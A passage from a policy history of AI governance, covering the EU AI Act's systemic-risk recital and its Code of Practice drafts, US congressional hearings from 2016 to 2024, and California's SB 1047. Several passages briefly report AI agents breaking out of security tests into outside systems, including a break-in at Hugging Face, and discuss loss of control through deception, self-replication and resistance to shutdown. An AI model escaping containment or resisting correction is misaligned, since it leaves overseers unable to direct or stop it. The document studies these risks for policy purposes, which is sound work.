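The adopted Act refers to control over general-purpose models in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before an EU law's articles. Recitals guide courts and officials in reading the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 110, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists possible systemic risks, including major accidents, damage to democratic processes and discriminatory content. It also lists risks identified by "international approaches". These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves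 or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy.

The drafters took most of this almost word for word from two documents only weeks old. The phrase about control and human intent comes from the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. The items on weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days earlier. The EU had taken part in both. The articles Spain circulated on 28 November contained no equivalent list. Governments that had just endorsed this wording abroad could hardly call it extreme in Brussels, which probably made the passage easy to accept at the end of a long negotiation.

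The recital therefore gave loss of control a place in European law but did not settle how much weight it should have against bias or privacy, which appeared in the same list. The Act left the ranking to the drafters of the code of practice, who had to identify the types of systemic risk and say how companies should manage them. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

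### Four versions of the Code of Practice

The AI Office, a new unit of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the July 2023 paper that had suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on each draft.

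The experts published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. The safety chapter of the final version (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out on 10 July 2025 in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Each version lists risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.

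| Version | Risks on the compulsory list | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Companies may add it |
| December 2024 | Hacking; the same weapons; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Companies must consider it |
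| March 2025 | Hacking; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | Hacking; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Companies must consider it and decide whether it is systemic | Companies must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |

Loss of control was included throughout. In December the experts renamed it "loss of human oversight" and merged automated AI research into it. In March they restored the old name because commenters had found it clearer.

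The drafters also changed what loss of control covers. The first draft defined it only as the "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The second added that this might threaten public safety or cause other systemic risks, and the third referred to "large-scale" threats to safety or security. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and list deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. This definition drops the condition about large-scale threats, so a short episode that people could reverse might count. That agrees with Stix and colleagues' reading that the code leaves open the possibility of recovery.

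By contrast, the chairs removed discrimination from the list of systemic risks. They explained in March that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The risks they had removed were serious, they wrote, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection law. This follows from the definition that the negotiators had adopted in 2023, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models. Help with building a bioweapon fits that definition easily, but biased answers are hard to fit into it because far weaker models also produce them.

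### The protest of spring 2025

The legislators who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading. In late March seven members of the Parliament, all of whom had led work on the Act for the Parliament or their political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported their alarm that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported that the signatories included the minister who had negotiated for the governments, and that they considered the ranking of systemic risks itself contrary to the law. They called the change "dangerous" and "undemocratic" and insisted that the negotiators had never intended it, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased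 in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

They feared that providers that "adopt more extreme political positions" might distort European elections, and the draft would not require those providers to check for this risk. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January, and his administration was attacking European technology rules. A coalition of campaign groups made a similar complaint in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) and stressed that the draft had also downgraded images of child sexual abuse and sexual images made without consent.

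American pressure may partly explain why rights came off the list, but the drafters kept or tightened the duties on weapons, hacking and loss of control, which fall almost entirely on American companies. The chairs said the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the top models, and that reason is enough to explain the removal. The protesters' best legal point was that the same sentence of the Act names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage.

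The final text gave them part of what they wanted. The four compulsory risks stayed, but signatories must now also list other possible risks from five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. They must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and both kinds of abusive image. They then decide for themselves which of these risks are systemic, and one essential test is whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A company can follow the procedure in good faith and still conclude that discrimination isn't systemic, but it must always treat loss of control as systemic. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish member, welcomed the result as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, but worried about how companies and officials would apply it.

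### What signatories must do about loss of control

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must describe tiers of each risk and the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when the signatory's models will reach the next tier. Before it puts a model on the European market, it works out scenarios in which people might lose control of the model, tests for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is clearly no more dangerous than one that has already passed. Samwald and colleagues regard at least 20 working days as appropriate for most such tests.

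The code sets out a detailed procedure but leaves the central judgement to the company, which writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, and can object. This goes much further than in 2017, when the Parliament could only declare control over machines essential. However, no article or commitment sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

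Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It is still bound by the Act and has to show in another way that it complies.

### The case for lighter rules

Meta's objection was part of an argument about the Act that dated from 2021. The most influential version was a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he argued that such burdens hurt young companies most because they cannot afford the lawyers that large American firms can. Those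 that succeed in Europe often move to the United States to raise money. On this view, if Europe regulates AI without producing it, it will buy its models from abroad and have little influence over how safe they are. Emmanuel Macron had similarly warned, three days after the December 2023 deal, that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

This argument concerns safety as well as money. On costs, the duties to manage systemic risk apply to very few companies. The code's drafters assumed that there would be only a small number of such models and providers, and wrote in March 2025 that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. Small firms also get simpler procedures. On safety, Kutterer argues that duties on a few model developers help the many European companies that build on those models and cannot inspect them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British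 research body, made the point by comparison with car engines, for which governments set safety standards instead of leaving the matter to whoever certifies each vehicle.

The timing also counts against the critics on general-purpose models. The rules for these models can't have created the gap, because Europe was already far behind in 2023 and they applied only from August 2025. They could still widen it, since investors may react to a law years before it takes effect, and a European developer that catches up with its rivals will cross the compute threshold as they did. Nobody has yet isolated the Act's effect on investment well enough to settle this.

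The competitiveness argument was aimed more at the high-risk rules than at those for systemic risk. When Draghi returned to the subject in September 2025, he said the code of practice had clarified responsibilities, but he wanted to pause the next stage, which covered high-risk systems in fields such as health and critical infrastructure. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay that would also cover the general-purpose rules. The Commission replied that it would not delay the rules.

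### The omnibus

Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package amending several laws at once, that would delay the high-risk duties due to apply from August 2026. The Commission's practical reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need to know how to comply. It also wanted to make it easier to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias and to reduce paperwork for smaller firms.

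In 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates. Rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, will apply from December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. They also agreed to ban systems that create sexual images of real people without consent. They left the duties on models with systemic risk unchanged.

The delay weakens the drafters' argument for taking discrimination off the code's compulsory list, which was that other chapters of the Act would deal with it. Under the code, developers of leading models have had to assess loss of control from the start, but the omnibus gives the supplier of a biased hiring tool until the end of 2027 before the Act's main duties apply. Older discrimination and data protection laws apply in the meantime, but they mostly help people after the harm has happened, whereas the Act was supposed to make suppliers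 look for it beforehand.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Spain proposed the AI Office in November 2023 and described it as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models.

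The summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken out of security tests and into outside systems tested the new powers almost at once. By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as the first real trial of those powers. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and the cases could open before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

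Some of the lawyers in Constantin's report doubt that the Act covers the incidents at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But the duty to assess systemic risk extends to risks from a model's development, a word that negotiators added in December 2023. Under Recital 110, such risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle. The answer may differ from model to model. The Commission has a good case where a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, and a much weaker one for an experimental model that it never meant to sell there. Under the third draft of the code, companies were only asked to consider notifying the AI Office about such experimental models when they used them heavily in-house.

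The code also contributes to the problem it is meant to control, because it requires companies to give their testers access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Testing a restrained model would understate its abilities, and the testers in several of the summer's incidents had removed safeguards for this reason. But Samwald and colleagues also required companies to secure such tests properly, and the Commission could build a case on that commitment without proving that anybody lost control of a model in the strict sense.

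Catastrophic risk was absent from the 2021 proposal but entered EU law in 2023 as part of "systemic risk", and signatories of the code must now always assess four dangers, including loss of control. Binding rules on high-risk uses still cover bias, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Privacy is protected mainly by data protection law. A model developer has to manage bias or privacy as a systemic risk only if the developer judges that it qualifies as one. The competitiveness argument led lawmakers to replace the Parliament's foundation-model article with a narrower duty and an accompanying code, and to delay the high-risk rules, but the duties on the most capable models remain in force.

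## Choosing witnesses: the US Congress, 2016–2024

In a congressional hearing the chair chooses the subject and most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses the rest. The witnesses read short statements, and each member then has a few minutes to question them. A danger normally enters the record only if a witness describes it or a member already worries about it. Somebody then has to write it into a report or a bill. Between 2016 and 2024 Congress heard leading researchers and executives describe pathogens made with the help of AI and machines that people could not control, but it passed no law that required AI developers to guard against them.

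### A hearing on competitiveness

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI, held by the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. The committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) described the hearing as a broad overview that would include "effects on commerce". The five witnesses were OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, a research director from Microsoft, a NASA scientist who worked on autonomous spacecraft, a professor of genomic medicine and the dean of a computer science school.

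In his opening remarks, published in full in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Sen. Ted Cruz cited a forecast that AI could double annual economic growth by 2035. He gave privacy one sentence, warned at greater length against ceding leadership to China and Russia, and did not mention discrimination or loss of control. The Register (2016) reported that the experts faced hard questions about how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors.

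Jobs were the other main theme. Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, reminded the room that Elon Musk expected robots to take over many jobs and asked what Congress should do "if a whole occupation is suddenly displaced", according to Inverse. Nelson cited only Musk's prediction about work, although Musk was better known for calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat and had helped found OpenAI partly for that reason.

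Brockman told the subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in 2025 that Brockman had put it between 10 and 100 years away, which gave senators little reason to act. In June 2018 Brockman testified before the House Science Committee at a hearing subtitled "With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility" (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and listed safety as one of OpenAI's three main divisions. More than four years before ChatGPT's release, then, members of Congress had heard about AGI from a company trying to build it.

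### May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

After ChatGPT's release, the subject moved to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. Both had spent years on the harms of social media and regretted that Congress had done so little about them. When he announced their first hearing, Hawley cited AI's implications for "elections, jobs, and security" (Fortune, 2023).

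Thirteen senators attended the hearing on 16 May 2023. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that Altman said a good deal about catastrophic risk. He proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Developers would have to test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked where the law should draw the line. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be more accurate.

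Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before any system reached 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Most of his examples were of current harms, such as false accusations, bad medical advice and election lies. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. She assured the senators that "these systems are within our control today".

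Early in the hearing, Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and described unemployment as the "biggest nightmare". Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that Altman had not yet said what it was. Invited by Blumenthal to reply, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world" but did not say how it might happen.

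Other senators followed their own specialities:

- Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that handles election law, tested ChatGPT on polling places and got a false address.
- Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about songwriters' copyright.
- Alex Padilla asked whether the models worked in languages other than English.
- Ossoff warned Altman that the subcommittee would look harshly on products that harmed children.
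- Lindsey Graham compared AI companies to nuclear power plants, which need a licence, and warned that no international arrangement would work without China.

Only John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, raised mass death directly with the witnesses. He asked them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. In reply, Altman made his most detailed proposals, and Montgomery called for transparency about training data.

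Near the end, Hawley listed harms including lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damaged elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and then turned to the open letter that had called for a pause in training. Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks but asked for time on later ones too. The law firm Akin Gump's memorandum to its clients that day listed the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security (Akin Gump, 2023).

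These witnesses had given the senators enough material to discuss catastrophe, but Altman raised the subject mainly when asked. Blumenthal mentioned private conversations with Altman about future dangers and a series of classified AI briefings for the Armed Services Committee, so the public record understates what at least some senators had heard.

### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Ten weeks later the same subcommittee held a hearing with almost the same title but very different witnesses. They were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers to warn about loss of control, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. All three had signed the statement on extinction published on 30 May. The transcript, a separate volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) subtitled "Principles for Regulation", lists only five senators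 as present.

Blumenthal opened this time with catastrophic risk, which had been missing in May. The senator said constituents kept using the word "scary" and focused on the idea of an out-of-control machine that might copy itself or create a pandemic virus. Blumenthal wanted an agency that would develop countermeasures as well as write rules.

Each witness then described a different part of the danger. Amodei focused on medium-term misuse, which he distinguished from short-term risks such as bias, privacy and misinformation, and from long-term threats from autonomous systems. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Some steps require knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. Models in 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, though unreliably, and Amodei saw a substantial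 risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for advanced chips, require safety tests before release, and pay for research on testing, since testers could not yet detect every dangerous ability.

Bengio named "loss of control of superhuman AIs" as a future risk and thought human-level AI was possible within a few years or decades. He recommended licences, much more safety research and a network of secure laboratories in several countries to prepare defences against rogue systems. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Bengio guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. Russell said he had worked for a decade on the question "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" His proposals included a compulsory kill switch for systems that copy themselves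 or break into other computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later.

The senators' questions changed less than the testimony did. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election, and all three witnesses spent several minutes on fake videos, labels and targeted propaganda. Klobuchar then asked about watermarks and telephone scams. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned and later condemned the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI, some for less than two dollars an hour. Blackburn described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

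China entered the discussion through a recommendation by one of the witnesses, Amodei, who had argued that control over chips would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict standards on its own companies. Hawley asked whether Congress should restrict components made in China and how an invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei replied that he worried more about American technology ending up in the wrong hands, but agreed that chip factories should move to the United States faster. Russell, who had just visited China, told the senators that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from its AI companies. Two years later, a House member played a clip of a robot army from *The Matrix* and turned directly to the danger of China's ambitions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

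Superhuman AI came up in the opening statements, and Blumenthal returned to it in the second round. But accounts of the hearing emphasized very different topics. Sen. Josh Hawley's office described questions about Big Tech's role in smaller companies, supply chains and offshored jobs in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, praised a substantive discussion of existential risk and highlighted quotations on global security in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023).

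The contrast between the May and July hearings suggests that the choice of witnesses strongly affects whether a hearing deals with catastrophe, although the statement on extinction had also made headlines in between. Members' interests affected the questions more than the choice of witnesses did, and several senators asked the July panel about much the same harms they had raised in May.

### Who testified in the six hearings

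The subcommittee held four more hearings in the series, up to September 2024. Rachel Leach examined all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and asked which beliefs about AI industry witnesses and senators had in common. The text gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. The appendix names 21 people, with these labels:

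| Label in the appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field, such as academia | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia without a link to industry | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 therefore had some tie to the technology industry. No witness is labelled as representing a trade union or a civil rights group. The table supports the view that industry was heavily represented, but the word "overwhelmingly" in the paper's abstract is too strong. The labels also group people with opposed views. Bengio, who is labelled partly as industry, asked for licences, while IBM's representative resisted them.

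Leach found three shared ideas. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Russell put the value of AGI at 14 quadrillion dollars or more, and senators often repeated such hopes without the witnesses' qualifications. The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, testified that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies build technology that carries American values, so strict rules would help China.

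These ideas mattered most for the choice of remedy, because people who believe that nobody can stop AI can take extinction seriously and still see little point in a pause. In May Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait", and Booker predicted that nobody would pause. Leach goes further and argues that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit its developers' power. That is hard to reconcile with their support for licences, since an agency that can refuse a licence can stop a product. Leach's study also rests on one person's reading of the testimony, and Leach was mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage.

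The topics of some hearings gave witnesses little reason to mention pathogens. The fourth dealt with journalism, and all but one of its witnesses came from media companies or their trade associations. The fifth dealt with election deepfakes. The last, in September 2024, gathered people who had worked inside or close to AI companies. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testified that AGI might be only three years away and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. By then the Senate's leaders had published their plan for AI.

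### The closed forums and the roadmap

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, complained that members at ordinary hearings each asked about a different issue for five minutes, which would never produce good policy. He instead organised a series of closed discussions with experts, together with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. His speech set out four goals (security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability) and declared that "innovation must be our North Star".

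Some policy experts expected existential risk to win support in this process. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by CSIS, the think tank where Schumer gave the speech, advised Congress to begin with existential risk. It argued that both parties took the danger seriously, that even a small chance of it deserved attention, as with asteroids, and that starting with the worst harms would prevent over-regulation. It also argued that support would erode if senators started with subjects they disagreed on.

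Schumer's group held nine forums between September and December 2023. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, union leaders and civil rights advocates came to the first. Hawley objected that the country's biggest monopolists were advising senators behind closed doors. Most of the other forums covered a single theme, such as innovation, the workforce, elections, or privacy and liability. The eighth, on 6 December, was called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended again, along with the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned about uncontrollable AI for two decades, and the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who thought such fears exaggerated. Many participants published their written statements, but the Senate released no transcript of the discussion.

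On 15 May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions as a roadmap for legislation. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, they mentioned existential risk only once in the roadmap and its accompanying material, when they noted that some people at one forum feared severe harm from AI while others were more optimistic.

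A count of one understates the senators' interest. They also asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and work out when the law should require tests before a model's release. But these were requests for further study, whereas for research the senators named a sum of money.

The composition of the eighth forum probably contributed to this result. Schumer's group had invited both believers in catastrophic risk and sceptics, so senators who wanted a text that both parties could sign could fairly report that experts disagreed. Nobody at the forum on innovation had to persuade an opponent that research was desirable. Concern about catastrophe crossed party lines, as CSIS said, but so did enthusiasm for spending on AI, which had no organised opponents. Advocates of action on catastrophic risk did have access to the Senate, where their donors already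 funded some congressional fellows. Civil society groups were also disappointed, and a coalition of them responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of neglecting discrimination and other present harms.

The group told the existing committees to write the bills, which returned the subject to the chairs whose separate interests Schumer had tried to get around. In July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have given the government's new AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but neither chamber voted on it.

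### IBM's argument and the narrower framework

The main concrete proposal for controlling dangerous models was to license them, and IBM opposed this most consistently. In May 2023 Graham asked IBM's Montgomery three times whether there should be an agency or a licence. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do most of the work and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. At one of Schumer's forums, Montgomery denied that AI was an existential risk.

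In 2024 Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, gave reporters a fuller case against licensing, Roll Call reported. IBM favoured open models, which outside developers can inspect and adapt. Padilla argued that many independent experts would find more faults than one company examining its own product, as they had with the Linux operating system. He also argued that courts should hold companies liable for the harm they cause, and that licences could protect large firms from competition, a danger Marcus had raised at the May hearing. IBM had an interest in this outcome, since it promoted open models while OpenAI kept its own closed. IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023, partly on AI.

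The case for openness is strong for ordinary faults but weaker for a model that can help make a weapon. Letting more people look for a flaw also lets more people exploit it, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Liability has a similar limit, because no company could pay for a pandemic the way a court can make it pay for a discriminatory hiring tool. Hawley, a critic of the technology companies, also preferred lawsuits, and in May 2023 he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade.

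Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body in late summer 2023, in a plan that also covered children, consumers and exports to rivals. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a narrower framework in a letter to Schumer's group. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for one of those fields. Companies that sold large amounts of computing power would have to report on their customers. Developers would need a licence before releasing a model, and the licence would depend only on safeguards against those four dangers.

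This met much of IBM's objection, because small companies and most open models would fall below the threshold and ordinary business uses would need no permission. It also answered the complaint that the risk was speculative, since the senators could point to known weapons and enemies. But by limiting the proposal to four kinds of misuse, they left out loss of control. A model that broke out of its developer's test site would have fallen to the proposed regulator only if it also helped with hacking or a weapon.

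Romney told Roll Call that a law was unlikely in 2024 because Congress moved "as slow as molasses", especially in an election year. In December the group, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, so even the senators most concerned about extreme risks now presented their bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

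### The House task force

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI under Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In June he told Roll Call that the task force was still gathering data on how to stop AI from explaining how to build a chemical or biological weapon, which he said could get "very complicated".

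The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. The 15 chapters covered subjects including privacy, civil rights, intellectual property, energy, small business, agriculture and health care, but none was devoted to catastrophic risk or loss of control. The task force recommended that existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors and that Congress proceed in steps. Like the EU's 2021 proposal, that approach does not cover a general-purpose model until someone uses it. The task force discussed weapons mainly in connection with national security and open models. It found limited evidence for restricting open models and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

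Lieu had more success with one easily pictured decision, the launch of a nuclear weapon. He and Sara Jacobs, another Californian Democrat, had proposed in the annual defence bill that a human must take part in any such decision. The defence act that Congress passed in December included a declaration to similar effect, though it placed no duty on AI developers.

By the end of 2024 Congress had heard detailed warnings about catastrophic risk and loss of control, but the Romney bill, which no longer covered loss of control, expired without a vote. Bias and privacy came up regularly in hearings and reports, but Congress passed neither a general law on algorithmic discrimination nor a comprehensive privacy law. Competitiveness was the main theme of Cruz's first hearing, and it shaped the Senate roadmap and the title of Romney's bill.

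## Defining catastrophe in a statute: California, New York and Illinois

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months before Mitt Romney and three other US senators proposed their framework on the same danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois then adopted most of its wording.

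### What a definition needs

A law against catastrophe must define the term before anyone can comply with it. Its drafters need to set a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage that separates a catastrophe from an ordinary accident. They also need to list the causes that count, because the minimum alone would cover a sufficiently destructive fire at a data centre. They need a threshold, usually in computing power or revenue, so that a company can work out in advance whether the law applies to it. Finally, they need to impose a duty, because a definition alone doesn't require anyone to act.

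### SB 1047: from dangerous abilities to reasonable care

Wiener's early draft based its safety test on what a model could do. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, developers could make a "positive safety determination" only if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to one. This is hard to show, because even if testers fail to get help with a nerve agent from a model, another user might succeed.

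In the final version developers instead had to take "reasonable care" not to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Courts already judge doctors and drivers by that standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that under this wording nobody had to prove anything or prevent every harm. The legal database entry AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the final list of critical harms:

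- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

Wiener's bill set a dollar threshold for damage but did not define "mass casualties". It did not list loss of control as a separate harm, and covered it mainly through the clause on models acting with limited oversight. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

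The duties were heavy for an American technology law. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, gave oversight to a new Frontier Model Division, but the final version had a Board of Frontier Models instead.

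The shutdown duty drew some of the strongest criticism. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if they feared someone might switch it off. The final text partly addressed this concern by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But that limit also weakened the duty where people would need it most, because if a model had copied itself onto outside computers, its developer would arguably no longer control those copies.

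### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in late August. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported it and that Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, thought it would damage innovation. Opponents often called the dangers speculative. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large AI models would make this easier.

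In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's threshold. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as huge ones, so a law about huge ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anybody used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

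One of these objections implies that the bill is too narrow, and the other that it is too broad. A test of what each model can do would have addressed the objection about small models, but Wiener had already moved away from such a test because it was hard to meet. The objection about uses has the same weakness as the EU's 2021 proposal, because a model in an ordinary chat window can teach someone to grow a pathogen.

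Competitiveness also influenced the decision. Newsom began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public good. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, covering matters such as deepfakes, online privacy and threats to infrastructure.

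### The expert report and SB 53

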